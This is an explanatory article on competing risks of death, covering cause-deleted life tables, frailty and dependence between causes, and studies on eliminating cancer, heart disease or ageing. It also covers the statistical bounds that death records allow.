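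| Added to women's life expectancy by falling death rates from the cause, 1970–2000 | 0.05 years | 2.23 years |

Averaged over the two sexes, progress against cancer added only about 0.2 years to life expectancy, and by itself would have lowered the gain from eliminating cancer by the same amount. But the gain rose by 0.73 years, so progress against other causes must have raised it by about 0.9. The gain from eliminating heart disease fell, because progress against heart disease lowered it by about 2.7 years and progress against everything else raised it by only about 0.4. These are rough estimates, since the two studies may not have grouped diseases in the same way.

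The official tables fit this explanation. The gain from eliminating cancer stopped rising in the 1990s, when falling cancer death rates added 0.43 years to men's life expectancy and 0.17 years to women's, more than in the previous two decades combined.

The increase in the years lost to cancer mostly reflected success against heart disease, so an increase like this does not show that medicine is failing against cancer. That success also narrowed the gap between the gains from eliminating each disease. In 1970, eliminating heart disease would have added 2.4 times as many years as eliminating cancer, but in 2000 it would have added only 1.2 times as many.

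### The economic value of progress against several diseases

Economists call two things complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable. Murphy and Topel argued that health improvements are complements for one another. They estimated how much people would pay for a longer or healthier life, and found that the fall in American mortality since 1970 had raised the value of further health improvements by about 18%.

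This is partly because lowering the hazard at one age raises the number of survivors at later ages in proportion to how many there would have been anyway. If 80% of people would otherwise reach 75, a given cut in an earlier hazard enables twice as many extra people to reach that age as it would if only 40% would otherwise reach it. People also have more to gain from avoiding one disease if they can expect many good years afterwards.

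Murphy and Topel valued a permanent 1% reduction in American cancer mortality at nearly $500 billion, counting the benefits to current and future generations. On that estimate, spending an extra $100 billion on cancer would be worthwhile even if it had only a one-in-five chance of achieving the reduction and otherwise did nothing.

### Whether people respond by preventing other diseases

Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999), in *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks*, argued that holding all other death rates fixed, as a cause-deleted life table does, can seriously understate the benefits of a programme against one disease. People who become less likely to die of that disease have more reason to protect themselves against others. An earlier version, *Disease Complementarities and the Evaluation of Public Health Interventions*, concluded that the total fall in mortality would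 generally exceed the direct medical effects.

The argument is simplest for someone who knows exactly when each disease would strike. If malaria will kill a child at three, there is no point in paying to postpone a fatal case of measles from age five to age ten. Parents would spend money only on postponing the earliest cause of death, until it would strike no earlier than the next. *Health investment complementarities under competing risks* (Dow, Philipson and colleagues, 1997), another early version of the argument, describes this as equalizing mortality across causes. If a public programme then removes malaria, spending money to prevent measles becomes worthwhile.

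Chang (2002), in *A Theory of Health Investment under Competing Mortality Risks*, showed that the equalizing argument fails when people do not know when each disease would strike. In the first section's example of 10,000 people, life expectancy would be 100 years with only cancer, 25 with only heart disease, and 20 with both. Preventing cancer therefore adds five years, whereas it would add nothing if only the earlier danger mattered. Some people would die of cancer first even though heart disease is the greater danger, so it makes sense to spend something on both.

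Chang still thought it plausible that people who became safer from one disease would spend more on preventing others, but only under certain conditions. With constant hazards, life expectancy is one divided by the sum of the hazards, so reducing one always makes reducing another more valuable. But people pay for prevention with money they could spend on other things. A longer life already spreads their money over more years, and paying for more prevention leaves even less for each year.

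Cheaper prevention of one disease is certain to raise spending on preventing all the others only if the extra value from added life exceeds these costs for every pair of diseases. If it doesn't for some pair, spending more on preventing one of the two diseases can lead people to spend less on preventing the other.

Chang gave an example in which people value yearly consumption $c$ at $c^{1-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A higher $\alpha$ means that the value of extra consumption falls faster as consumption rises. Chang considered the condition quite feasible here, because most people's lifetime wealth and life expectancy are large. But people who already spend the optimal amount on prevention meet the condition only if $\alpha$ is below one half. The response that Dow and colleagues expected is therefore possible in this model, but the arithmetic of competing risks does not guarantee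 it.

### Evidence from tetanus vaccination and malaria control

Dow and colleagues looked for this response among pregnant women in Malawi, Tanzania, Zambia and Zimbabwe. A United Nations programme had vaccinated many of them against tetanus, which protects their newborns. *The Production of Child Health in Kenya* (Mwabu, 2008) reports that Dow and colleagues used household survey data on the same mothers over time and found that vaccination had a strong positive effect on the chance that a baby would reach a given birth weight. Tetanus vaccination does not directly make babies heavier, so they concluded that mothers took better care of themselves during pregnancy once their babies were more likely to survive.

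Mwabu found a similar association in a Kenyan survey from 1994, but did not test whether mothers' behaviour explained it. The survey had birth weights for only 4,038 of 7,482 children, mostly those born in clinics, although Mwabu tried to correct for this. A referee also objected that the model was inconsistent, because Mwabu assumed that vaccination had no direct effect on birth weight and then estimated a positive one. Mwabu replied that the estimate captured unmeasured changes in mothers' care, and would fall to zero if the survey had recorded them all. That answer is reasonable, but it means that Mwabu did not observe the changes in care, which are the central step in the argument.

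Rossi and Villar (2020), in *Private Health Investments under Competing Risks*, called the African vaccination evidence "only suggestive" because the vaccination campaigns may have included other services that improved mothers' health directly. A better test would measure what families spend on health, and malaria control in Senegal made such a test possible.

In 2009, Senegal began distributing mosquito nets nationwide to young children and pregnant women, free or for at most one euro, compared with a market price of 10 to 12 euros. Public clinics made malaria treatment free the following year. Rossi and Villar compared areas where malaria had been common with areas where it had been rare, using surveys that covered 1,594 households in both 2006–07 and 2011. Because nets and treatment now cost families almost nothing, any increase in their spending on children's health probably went mainly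 to other diseases.

In the areas with more malaria, average yearly health spending per child rose from 1,720 to 5,215 CFA francs (about 2.6 to 7.9 euros). In the other areas, it started at 7,335 francs and did not change significantly. The share of households that spent nothing on their children's health fell by 17.7 percentage points in the areas with more malaria and by 4.7 points in the others.

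The evidence is stronger for whether families spent anything than for how much they spent. When Rossi and Villar followed the same mothers over time, the difference in average spending was no longer statistically significant. The difference in the logarithm of spending, which is less affected by a few very large bills, was significant, as was the fall in the share of households spending nothing. In separate surveys, parents' efforts to get treatment for other illnesses, such as diarrhoea, also increased more in areas with more malaria.

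This was not a randomized experiment, and the two groups of areas were very different. About 83% of households in the areas with more malaria were rural, compared with 30% elsewhere, and they were much poorer. Their health spending might have caught up anyway, but Rossi and Villar found no sign in earlier surveys that efforts to get treatment were already catching up. The increase was also larger in districts that received more nets, and it did not extend to spending on adults, who are less likely to die of malaria. The results are therefore better evidence than the birth weights that, when one danger is removed, families do more about others, at least where a single disease had made other precautions seem hardly worth paying for.

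## When causes of death share a source

A cause-deleted life table assigns people saved from one disease the same risk of dying from other diseases as everyone else their age. This would have been wrong in Senegal, because malaria control also changed what families did about other illnesses. Other links between causes of death can make the gain from removing one cause smaller or larger than the table shows.

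### Links between causes of death

Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, heart disease and chronic lung disease. Many of the people a cure for lung cancer would save are smokers, who would still have a smoker's risk of dying from the other two diseases. They would die sooner than the average person their age, so the calculation overstates the gain. This is an example of positive dependence, in which people threatened early by one cause tend to be threatened early by the others. A fall in smoking would avoid the problem, because it would lower all three risks in the same people.

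Other differences between people are harder to see. Some are more vulnerable than others of their age to almost every disease, for reasons that no medical record captures. Demographers call these unobserved differences frailty. Vaupel and Yashin, in *The Deviant Dynamics of Death in Heterogeneous Populations*, wrote the hazard that a person of age $a$ faces from cause $j$ as

$$[w_j z_0 + (1-w_j) z_j]\,\mu_j(a).$$

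Here $\mu_j(a)$ is the hazard for a standard person, $z_0$ is an individual's general frailty, and $z_j$ is that individual's specific vulnerability to cause $j$. The weight $w_j$, between 0 and 1, sets how much general frailty matters for that cause. If two diseases both have positive weights, people saved from one are more likely than average to die soon of the other. Frailty therefore reduces the gain from removing either disease, just as smoking does.

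One disease can also make another more deadly. Heart disease may hasten the death of someone with chronic lung disease, even though official statistics count only the lung disease as the cause. Eliminating heart disease would then postpone some deaths from lung disease, and life expectancy would rise by more than the table shows. Eliminating lung disease would raise it by less than the table shows, because some of the people saved would still have diseased hearts.

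How a disease is eliminated matters too. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, suggested that a cure for lung cancer might lead more people to smoke. Suppose that a fifth of people smoke and that smoking shortens a smoker's life by ten years, three of them because of lung cancer. Smoking then shortens the average life across the whole population by two years. A cure would reduce this loss to 1.4 years, but if the share of smokers then rose above 29%, the loss would exceed two years. A campaign that reduced lung cancer by persuading people not to smoke would also reduce heart disease. The cause-deleted table leaves out both effects.

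Dependence can also be negative, so that people threatened early by one cause tend to be safer from another. Vaupel and Yashin thought that a cure for cancer might raise the death rate from heart disease and lower the death rate from car accidents. In the population they had in mind, healthy people die of one cause and debilitated people die of two others. Curing one of those two diseases leaves more debilitated people alive, which raises the death rate from the other disease and lowers the death rate from the cause that kills healthy people. If car accidents mostly kill the healthy and active, people saved from cancer have a lower than average risk of dying in one, and the cause-deleted table slightly understates how long they would live.

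### A population of frail and robust people

A small example shows how much frailty can matter. Suppose 10,000 people, half of them frail and half robust, can die only of cancer or heart disease. Over twenty years, a frail person has a 50% chance of escaping each disease, and a robust person has a 90% chance. Within each group, the two diseases are independent and equally dangerous at every moment.

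With both diseases present, 25% of the frail and 81% of the robust survive the twenty years, or 1,250 frail and 4,050 robust people, for a total of 5,300. Without cancer, 2,500 frail and 4,500 robust people survive, for a total of 7,000. Removing cancer keeps 1,700 more people alive.

A demographer who cannot tell the frail from the robust sees only that 4,700 people died, half of them from cancer. By Chiang's rule, the chance of surviving if cancer were eliminated is $0.53^{0.5}$, or about 0.728. The demographer would expect 7,280 survivors, a gain of 1,980. That gain is too high by about a sixth.

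The error arises because curing cancer changes who is still alive. At the end of the twenty years, frail people make up 24% of the survivors in the population with cancer and 36% in the population without it. The death rate from heart disease is about 1.2% a year in the first population and 1.6% in the second, although no individual's risk of heart disease has changed. The demographer used the lower rates. Vaupel and Yashin showed that whenever general frailty affects both causes of death, progress against one raises the observed death rate from the other.

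Keyfitz expected dependence between causes of death to be mostly positive, and concluded that the calculated gain from eliminating one of them is an upper limit. The example is consistent with this, since the calculated gain is 1,980 and the true gain is 1,700. But the true gain can exceed the calculated one if the eliminated disease had been hastening deaths from other causes, if its removal leads people to take better care of themselves, or if dependence is negative. To illustrate negative dependence, suppose that half the 10,000 people have a 50% chance of escaping cancer and a 90% chance of escaping heart disease, and that the other half have these chances reversed. Then 4,500 survive when both diseases are present and 7,000 survive when cancer is eliminated, a gain of 2,500. The demographer would calculate a gain of about 2,210.

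### What the comparison holds fixed

Keyfitz's claim compares two explanations of the same observed deaths. Another way to measure the effect of dependence is to fix each disease's net probability, the chance of dying of it if it were the only danger. In the population of frail and robust people, each disease has a twenty-year net probability of 30%. If the diseases were independent with those same net probabilities, 70% of 70% would survive, or 4,900 people.

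| | Alive with both diseases | Alive without cancer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared frailty | 5,300 | 7,000 | 1,700 |
| Independent, same observed deaths | 5,300 | 7,280 | 1,980 |
| Independent, same net probabilities | 4,900 | 7,000 | 2,100 |

Shared frailty lowers the gain in both comparisons, but for different reasons. If the observed deaths are fixed, heart disease will kill more people after the cure than the demographer expects. If the net probabilities are fixed, heart disease kills the same number after the cure with or without shared frailty, but shared frailty reduces the number who die before the cure because the two diseases tend to threaten the same people.

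Demographers hold the observed deaths fixed because they can count them. Someone who separately estimates the danger of each disease, or of each route to an AI catastrophe, starts from net probabilities. If they overlook positive dependence, they overestimate the total danger, whereas a demographer who overlooks it underestimates the danger that remains after a cure.

### How much frailty could reduce the gain

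We can roughly estimate the size of the effect in real populations by extending the earlier example, in which the hazard rises by 10% with each year of age and cancer makes up a fifth of it. Eliminating cancer in that example added 2.2 years to life expectancy. Now suppose each person has a frailty that multiplies the hazards of all diseases throughout life, and the average frailty at birth is 1.

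Vaupel and Yashin reported that estimates from Swedish and white American populations put the variance of frailty at birth between 0.1 and 1. They modeled frailty with a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for quantities that cannot be negative. With a variance of 1, the most vulnerable tenth of people have more than 2.3 times the average hazard, and the least vulnerable tenth have at most about a tenth of it.

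In that case, the share of people who survive to a given age is $S = 1/(1+H)$, where $H$ is the total hazard up to that age for a person of average frailty. Eliminating cancer multiplies $H$ by 0.8. Writing $H$ in terms of the observed survival probability gives

$$S_{\text{without cancer}} = \frac{1}{1+0.8H} = \frac{S}{0.8+0.2S},$$

whereas a calculation that ignores frailty gives $S^{0.8}$. At the age when half the population is still alive, the formula with frailty shows that 55.6% would be alive without cancer, compared with 57.4% if we ignore frailty. Over all ages, the gain in life expectancy falls from 2.2 years to about 1.5. With a variance of 0.1, it falls only to about 2.1.

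Frailty could thus remove between a twentieth and a third of the gain in this example. The range is wide partly because estimates of the variance depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. The example also assumes that frailty affects every disease equally. Real diseases probably share only part of their frailty, which would make the reduction smaller.

### Evidence from Dutch death certificates

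The age and cause of each death cannot by themselves show how causes depend on each other, but death certificates often list other diseases the person had. In *Gains in life expectancy after elimination of major causes of death* (1999), Mackenbach, Kunst and colleagues used this information to estimate what people saved from one disease might die of next.

The sample contained 5,975 certificates from deaths in the Netherlands in 1990. About 30% of the deaths were from cancer and other tumours, 30% from cardiovascular diseases (diseases of the heart and blood vessels, including stroke), 20% from respiratory diseases and 20% from other diseases. The sample excluded accidents, other external causes and deaths with no clear cause. It gave more weight to ages at which deaths accounted for more of the population's lost years of life.

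For each death, they accepted the underlying cause that the national statistics office had assigned. They then counted another condition on the certificate as a competing cause if it met three rules:

- It was not a complication or side effect of the underlying cause or of another competing cause. Pneumonia brought on by lung cancer did not count, since it would disappear along with the cancer.
- It was chronic or had lasting consequences, which ruled out influenza.
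- It could have become the underlying cause of a later death, or could have led to a disease that did. This let in obesity and high blood pressure.

They found 2,762 competing causes, or about 46 for every 100 deaths. People who had died of cancer usually had the fewest. The next table compares the other groups with them, using odds ratios adjusted for age and sex. The odds of having a condition are the number of people with it divided by the number without it. A ratio of 2 means the odds were twice as high as among people who died of cancer.

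| Competing cause | Died of cardiovascular disease | Died of respiratory disease | Died of other diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer and other tumours | 0.77 | 1.15 | 0.86 |
| Ischaemic heart disease (narrowed heart arteries) | 1.31 | 1.56 | 2.23 |
| Stroke and related diseases | 3.62 | 2.64 | 4.07 |
| Other cardiovascular diseases | 4.98 | 6.38 | 3.32 |
| Chronic obstructive lung disease | 1.29 | 0.63 | 1.13 |
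| All other diseases | 2.51 | 4.59 | 3.44 |

The differences for cancer and chronic lung disease were small enough to be due to chance. They were clearest for stroke, other cardiovascular diseases and the mixed group of all other diseases, in which diabetes and dementia were the most common. A summary box in the paper reverses the comparison between cancer and cardiovascular deaths, but the tables and abstract both show that people who died of cancer had fewer competing causes.

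To turn these ratios into years of life, Mackenbach and colleagues assumed that they also applied to the risk of dying. If diabetes was 2.5 times as common, in terms of odds, among people who died of cardiovascular disease as among people who died of cancer, then people saved from cardiovascular disease would be 2.5 times as likely to die of diabetes as people saved from cancer. They recalculated the gains on this basis:

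| Eliminated cause | Men, usual method | Men, revised | Women, usual method | Women, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer and other tumours | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.38 | 3.38 |
| Cardiovascular diseases | 4.93 | 4.02 | 4.52 | 3.37 |
| Respiratory diseases | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Other diseases | 2.51 | 1.91 | 2.76 | 1.92 |

By the usual method, eliminating cardiovascular disease would add 1.1 years more to men's life expectancy than eliminating cancer. After the revision, the difference was 0.19 years for men and zero for women. The gain from eliminating respiratory diseases fell by half.

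Nearly all of the fall from 4.93 to 4.02 years must have come from the mixed group that included diabetes and dementia. The high odds ratios for stroke and other cardiovascular diseases did not contribute, because the researchers eliminated all cardiovascular diseases, leaving none as competing causes. A cure for a single heart condition would leave the other cardiovascular diseases in place, so the usual method might overstate its benefit by more.

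The revision corrects only the relative size of the gains. The certificates describe people who died, and the researchers had no matching information on the diseases of the living. They could tell that people saved from heart disease would be less healthy than people saved from cancer, but not whether people saved from cancer would be less healthy than average. They therefore left the gain for cancer unchanged and adjusted the others relative to it. If people saved from cancer are also less healthy than average, all the figures in the revised columns are too high.

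Death certificates are also a poor record of competing causes. Official guidelines discourage doctors from listing conditions that did not contribute to the death. Mackenbach and colleagues thought that Dutch doctors nevertheless listed whatever seemed relevant, and they saw no reason to expect more omissions for some causes of death than for others. But a doctor certifying a death from advanced cancer may feel less need to mention the patient's diabetes. If so, some of the difference between cancer and heart disease would come from how doctors fill in certificates.

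The researchers tested two other assumptions. In the main calculation, they assumed that the extra risk of people with competing causes would stay high for the rest of their lives, although those saved would live another 8 to 15 years on average. If the extra risk instead shrank by 10% a year, the gain for men from eliminating cardiovascular disease would be 4.34 years. They also assumed that cardiovascular disease had not hastened deaths from other causes. If eliminating the disease saved everyone who had it when they died of something else, the gain would be 4.55 years, which is still below the original 4.93 even though this assumption is almost certainly too generous.

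These results suggest that how an intervention works matters as much as which disease it targets. Competing causes reduce the gain only if the intervention leaves them in place. Treating a patient's blocked artery doesn't reduce their risk of lung cancer, but persuading them to stop smoking 20 years earlier would have reduced the risk of both. Mackenbach and colleagues therefore favoured prevention aimed at shared risk factors, particularly for cardiovascular disease.

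### Ageing as a common source

Keyfitz took this reasoning further. A rule for allocating research money among diseases must start from a list of them, and he worried that the diseases on the official list might be "mere variants of the same underlying disease entity". If cancer and heart disease are just different ways in which ageing cells fail, eliminating either may make little difference, and medicine should aim at ageing itself. He also gave a milder version, in which each disease results from some combination of deeper causes and treating it acts on them only indirectly and inefficiently.

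The cause-deleted life table already includes the rise in every death rate with age, so ageing does not by itself make it wrong. Diseases can all become more common with age and still be independent among people of the same age. The calculation goes wrong if some people age faster than others, because a person saved from cancer at 70 may have the heart of an 80-year-old. Ageing at different speeds is one possible source of frailty.

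Slowing ageing would have a very different effect from eliminating a disease. Stroustrup (2018), in *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging*, describes two common ways to model a treatment that extends life. One multiplies the hazard at every age by the same fraction, as the removal of a disease does if the disease makes up a constant share of the hazard. The other stretches the survival curve along the age axis:

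$$S_{\text{new}}(t) = S_{\text{old}}(\lambda t).$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.9, people age at nine-tenths of the usual speed, and life expectancy rises from 80 years to 80/0.9, or about 89. In the example with a rising hazard, slowing ageing by less than 3% would add as much to life expectancy as eliminating cancer. This arithmetic does not show that such a slowdown would be easier to achieve than a cure for cancer.

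People who aged more slowly would still mostly die of the same diseases. *Tragedy and delight*, a paper on the ethics of slower ageing, explains that slower ageing in laboratory animals reduces the risk of cancer at any given age, but may leave the lifetime risk about the same because the animals live longer. The share of deaths due to each disease could therefore stay the same while everyone lived years longer.

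### Estimates of the benefit from slowing ageing

Olshansky, Carnes and Cassel (1990), in *In search of Methuselah*, asked how far death rates would have to fall for life expectancy at birth to reach levels between 80 and 120 years. They concluded that without major breakthroughs in controlling the rate of ageing, life expectancy at age 50 should not exceed 35 more years.

In Discover's *Staying Alive*, the biologist Richard Miller draws on Olshansky's research to compare curing diseases with slowing ageing. By his account, the average 50-year-old woman would live to 95 if doctors could cure cancer, heart disease, stroke and diabetes, or to 115 if they could slow her ageing as much as scientists have slowed it in rodents. The second figure depends on people responding as rodents do, which nobody has shown.

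In *Substantial Health And Economic Returns From Delayed Aging* (2013), Goldman, Cutler and colleagues considered more modest changes. They simulated the future health of Americans over 50, using survey data on how illnesses and disabilities develop. In each scenario, medical progress took place between 2010 and 2030 and then stopped.

| Scenario | Remaining life expectancy at 51, in 2030 | Gain |
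|---|---|---|
| Existing official projection | 35.8 years | |
| New cases of cancer fall by 25% | 36.9 years | 1.1 years |
| New cases of heart disease fall by 25% | 36.6 years | 0.8 years |
| Ageing slows | 38.0 years | 2.2 years |

Slower ageing added twice as much as progress against cancer, but the scenarios did not involve equal amounts of progress. In the ageing scenario, the risk of death and the risk of developing each major chronic disease fell by 1.25% for every year of age above 50, so all these risks were 25% lower at age 70 and 50% lower at 90. The two disease scenarios each changed only one disease, by 25%, and their gains add up to 1.9 years, nearly as much as slower ageing. Goldman and colleagues also left out the cost of the research and its chance of success, which a government would need to know before moving money from cancer research to ageing.

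*The economic value of targeting aging* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021) estimated that Americans would pay $38 trillion for a slowdown in ageing that added one year to life expectancy. Scott and colleagues also modelled metformin, a diabetes drug that may protect against several diseases of old age, and found that its total value was well above the sum of the values of its effects on each disease taken separately. The gain from removing both cancer and heart disease exceeds the sum of the separate gains in the same way. The metformin result itself is much weaker evidence. It relies on figures, taken from a study of 41,204 men with diabetes, in which new cases of cancer fall to about a third of their usual number after five years. Scott and colleagues cautioned that a large trial was still needed to confirm the drug's effect.

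The largest recent estimate comes from Ashwin, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases*. They used an algorithm to sort 304 diseases and injuries into four groups by the ages at which each did the most harm. Eliminating the diseases that become steadily more harmful with age would add 17.4 years to global life expectancy. Eliminating those that mainly harm infants would add 3.3 years, and eliminating the groups that peak in early and late adulthood would add 0.8 and 1.2 years respectively.

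They also found increasing returns from reducing the diseases in the ageing group. By 2100, halving these diseases would improve the world's health 3.2 times as much as reducing them by a quarter, and eliminating them would improve it 10.7 times as much. For the other three groups, the benefit rose roughly in proportion to the reduction.

These results do not show that the diseases have a common source. The ageing group includes most of what kills old people: heart disease, dementia, type 2 diabetes, chronic lung disease, kidney disease and some cancers. The arithmetic of competing risks would give a large gain and increasing returns from eliminating the group even if each disease had a separate origin, as it did for the five identical causes in the earlier table. Ashwin and colleagues say their grouping does not imply that a single biological process of ageing exists or that anyone could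 alter one.

### Objections to aiming at ageing

Life expectancy at older ages has risen a great deal without any treatment for ageing. In 1990, Olshansky and colleagues proposed a limit of 35 more years for life expectancy at age 50. Japanese women passed it in 1996, as Oeppen and Vaupel (2002) pointed out. Olshansky later told the journalist Haycock that the more optimistic forecasters had been wrong too, because death rates in Japan, France and the United States had not fallen fast enough to match their predictions. Even so, the Japanese figures show that 35 years was too low a limit on what progress against particular diseases and risk factors could achieve.

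*An Evolution-Based Model of Causation for Aging-Related Diseases and Intrinsic Mortality* gives another measure of this progress, the age at which women can expect to live another ten years. Between 1950 and 2008, that age rose by about 8 years in Sweden and 12 in Japan. The paper argues that changes in risk factors can bring substantial gains because each factor affects several diseases. Public health measures may therefore already provide some of the benefit of attacking a common source without slowing ageing.

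Some comparisons also start from low estimates for single diseases. *The Rationale for Delaying Aging and the Prevention of Age-Related Diseases* puts the gain in life expectancy from eliminating all cardiovascular disease at 2.87 years, less than half the 6.73 years in the official American tables for 1989–91. A slowdown in ageing would have to be more than twice as large to look equally worthwhile against the higher figure.

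A stronger argument for slowing ageing is that it could lengthen life without lengthening the time people spend with disabilities. Morton (2026), in *Interpreting the Morbidity Gap*, notes that eliminating a highly fatal disease such as cancer increases that time, because more people reach ages at which disability is common. Removing a source of both death and disability can avoid this. In one of Morton's illustrations, a risk factor accounts for up to 18% of deaths and 15% of disability at older ages. Removing it raises life expectancy from 83.6 to 85.3 years and still reduces the healthy life lost to illness and disability by about 0.7 years. In the simulation by Goldman and colleagues, slower ageing likewise raised the number of older Americans without disabilities much more than progress against cancer or heart disease did.

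Biologists do not know whether ageing is one process that a single treatment could slow. Discover reported that it was unclear whether ageing could be separated from the diseases that accompany it. If ageing is a collection of processes, a drug might slow those that lead to heart disease and leave those that lead to cancer or dementia unchanged. People it saved from heart disease would then face the other diseases at their usual rates.

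## Why death records cannot show whether causes are independent

A shared source reduces the gain from removing one cause by an amount that depends on how closely it links the causes. Ordinary death records contain no information about how close that link is. In the example of frail and robust people, the demographer expected 7,280 people to survive without cancer, but the true number was 7,000. Records for a million such people would not have corrected the mistake, because they would fit both answers equally well.

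### Different populations with identical records

Suppose 100 people are alive at 69. Cancer can kill them only at 70 and heart disease only at 75. The records show 20 deaths from cancer and 40 from heart disease, and 40 people are still alive at 76.

A cure for cancer would have saved 20 people at 70. How many of them would have reached 76 depends on how many would have died of heart disease at 75, which nobody observed. Here are three populations that fit the records:

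| | Positive dependence | Independence | Negative dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die of cancer at 70, would otherwise die of heart disease at 75 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Die of cancer at 70, would otherwise reach 76 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Die of heart disease at 75 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Reach 76 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Would reach 76 if cancer were cured | 40 | 50 | 60 |

The death records are the same in all three populations, but the cure keeps nobody alive to 76 in one and 20 people in another. In the third, the causes are independent. Heart disease killed half of the 80 people who escaped cancer, so we assume that it would also have killed half of the 20 who did not. The cure therefore keeps 10 people alive to 76.

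The same construction works for any death records. For every set of dependent latent times, there is an independent set that produces exactly the same data on time and cause of death. The statistician David Cox described this result in a 1962 book, and Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved it for any number of causes. Let $Q_j(t)$ be the probability that a person survives to age $t$ and later dies of cause $j$. The matching independent latent times have the hazards

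$$r_j(t) = -\frac{Q_j'(t)}{\sum_i Q_i(t)}.$$

The top of the fraction, with its minus sign, is the rate at which people die of cause $j$ at age $t$, and the bottom is the share of people still alive. The fraction is therefore the ordinary death rate from that cause, the starting point for a cause-deleted life table. So the table describes the one population with independent causes of death that fits the records, whether or not the real population resembles it.

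Researchers had often been pleased to find that a model with independent causes fitted their data. Tsiatis pointed out that such a model can always be made to fit, so a good fit is no evidence of independence. The error can be large. In one of Tsiatis's examples, the probability of escaping one cause until time $t_1$ and another until time $t_2$ is

$$\exp(-0.1t_1 - 0.2t_2 - 0.02t_1t_2).$$

If only the first cause operated, 37% of people would survive to time 10. But the observed hazard from that cause is $0.1 + 0.02t$, so an error-free calculation that assumes independence gives only 14%. The dependence in this example is negative, and the calculation makes the first cause look much more dangerous than it is.

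### The limits that records do set

Death records still rule out some answers. The statistician Arthur Peterson worked out the limits in 1976, and an early version of *Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer* (Honoré and Lleras-Muney, 2004) illustrates them with a simple case. Suppose that by age 60, 15% of people have died of cardiovascular disease and 10% have died of cancer. If cancer had been the only danger, that 10% would still have died of it, so at most 90% could be alive. Of the 15% who died of cardiovascular disease, anywhere from none to all might have died of cancer by 60 instead. Survival to 60 with cancer as the only danger therefore lies between 75% and 90%.

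The same reasoning limits the gain from a cure. With both diseases present, 75% of people are alive at 60. A cure for cancer would save another 10% from dying of it, but anywhere from none to all of them might die of cardiovascular disease before 60. Between 75% and 85% would then be alive. In general, the gain in survival to age $t$ from removing cancer lies between zero and its crude probability $F_c(t)$:

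$$0 \le S_{-c}(t) - S(t) \le F_c(t).$$

As before, $S_{-c}(t)$ is survival without cancer and $S(t)$ is survival with all causes present.

In the example of frail and robust people, cancer killed 2,350 of the 10,000, so the gain from removing it could be anything from zero to 2,350 people. The true gain of 1,700 and the demographer's estimate of 1,980 both fall inside that range.

The lower limit is reached if everyone saved from cancer dies of something else before age $t$, and the upper limit if none of them do, however old they are. Both are hard to believe over a long period, but only knowledge from outside the records can exclude them. Bedford and Meilijson note in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other* that Peterson's limits are the tightest possible at any single age but not for a whole survival curve. For example, survival with cancer as the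 only danger cannot stay at 80% throughout a decade in which the records show people dying of cancer, even if 80% is within the limits at every age.

### The American war on cancer

President Nixon declared war on cancer in 1971. Three decades later, many people thought the war had failed, because the age-adjusted death rate from cancer had barely changed, from 198.7 per 100,000 in 1973 to 198.6 in 2000. Death rates from cardiovascular disease had fallen sharply over the same period. In *Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer*, Honoré and Lleras-Muney (2006) asked whether that fall had hidden progress against cancer. It could have done so through shared frailty. If people prone to cardiovascular disease were also prone to cancer, then preventing cardiovascular deaths would have kept more cancer-prone people alive.

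The study used American death records and census counts for people aged 45 to 80 in 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000, broken down by age, sex, race and cause of death. Peterson's limits alone were too wide to show whether cancer survival had risen or fallen.

To narrow the bounds, Honoré and Lleras-Muney assumed that medical and social change had multiplied everyone's latent time for cancer by one number and everyone's latent time for cardiovascular disease by another. The two diseases could depend on each other in any way, as long as the underlying pattern was the same in both years. They also assumed that deaths from all other causes were independent of both diseases.

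They then tried many pairs of multipliers. For each pair, a computer searched for a joint distribution of latent times that would reproduce the 1970 records and, once the times were multiplied, the records for the later year. They rejected the pair if no distribution could do both. This narrows the range because a pattern of dependence that fits one year's deaths often cannot fit the other's.

Honoré and Lleras-Muney found that time until death from cancer had increased by about 10% for white men and 20% for white women. In the 2004 draft, the same kind of calculation with independent diseases gave only about 6% and 9%. The supplement to the published article, *Supplement to "Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer"* (2006), gives a similar comparison for cancers other than lung cancer, whose death rate mostly reflects how many people smoked in earlier decades:

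| Increase in time until death from cancers other than lung cancer, 1970–2000 | Assuming independence | Allowing dependence |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 7.5–7.6% | 23.6–24.9% |
| White women | 33.4–34.6% | 45.5–45.8% |
| Black men | 9.1–9.3% | 11.8–11.9% |
| Black women | 23.9–25.0% | 30.8–31.9% |

The supplement's text gives 19% for white men instead of 24%. The figures for Black Americans are less reliable because the census missed more of them and their recorded ages were less accurate.

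The study also calculated bounds on how much eliminating cancer would raise life expectancy. At 2000 death rates, the gain would have been between 0.3 and 1.37 years for white men aged 45, and between zero and 1.2 years for white women. These figures count only years lived before 80, so they leave out much of the benefit.

Another result supports the earlier argument that progress against one disease makes progress against others more valuable, this time without assuming independence. Given the improvement in cardiovascular disease, progress against cancer raised a white man's chance of living past 75 by 2.7 to 10.8 percentage points. Without that improvement, the same progress would have raised it by at most 2.2 points.

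These results depend heavily on the assumption about multipliers. When Honoré and Lleras-Muney kept it for cancer but dropped it for cardiovascular disease, the change in white men's time until death from cancer could have been anywhere from a 35% fall to a 112% rise. The assumption is also only roughly true. When they allowed different multipliers before and after age 60, white men's time until death from cancer rose by 22–27% at the younger ages but only 1–9% at the older ones. The study gives good reason to think that the raw death rates understated progress against cancer, but the narrow ranges in the table make the size of that progress look more certain than it is.

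### Assuming a form of dependence

Another approach is to assume a particular form of dependence and see how much the answer changes as it gets stronger. Statisticians often do this with a copula, a function $C$ that combines the survival probabilities for separate causes into the probability of escaping all of them. For cancer and heart disease,

$$P(\text{escape both until age } t) = C(S_c(t), S_h(t)).$$

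If the diseases are independent, $C(u,v)$ is simply $uv$. If they share a frailty that follows a gamma distribution with variance $\theta$, it is

$$C(u,v) = (u^{-\theta} + v^{-\theta} - 1)^{-1/\theta}.$$

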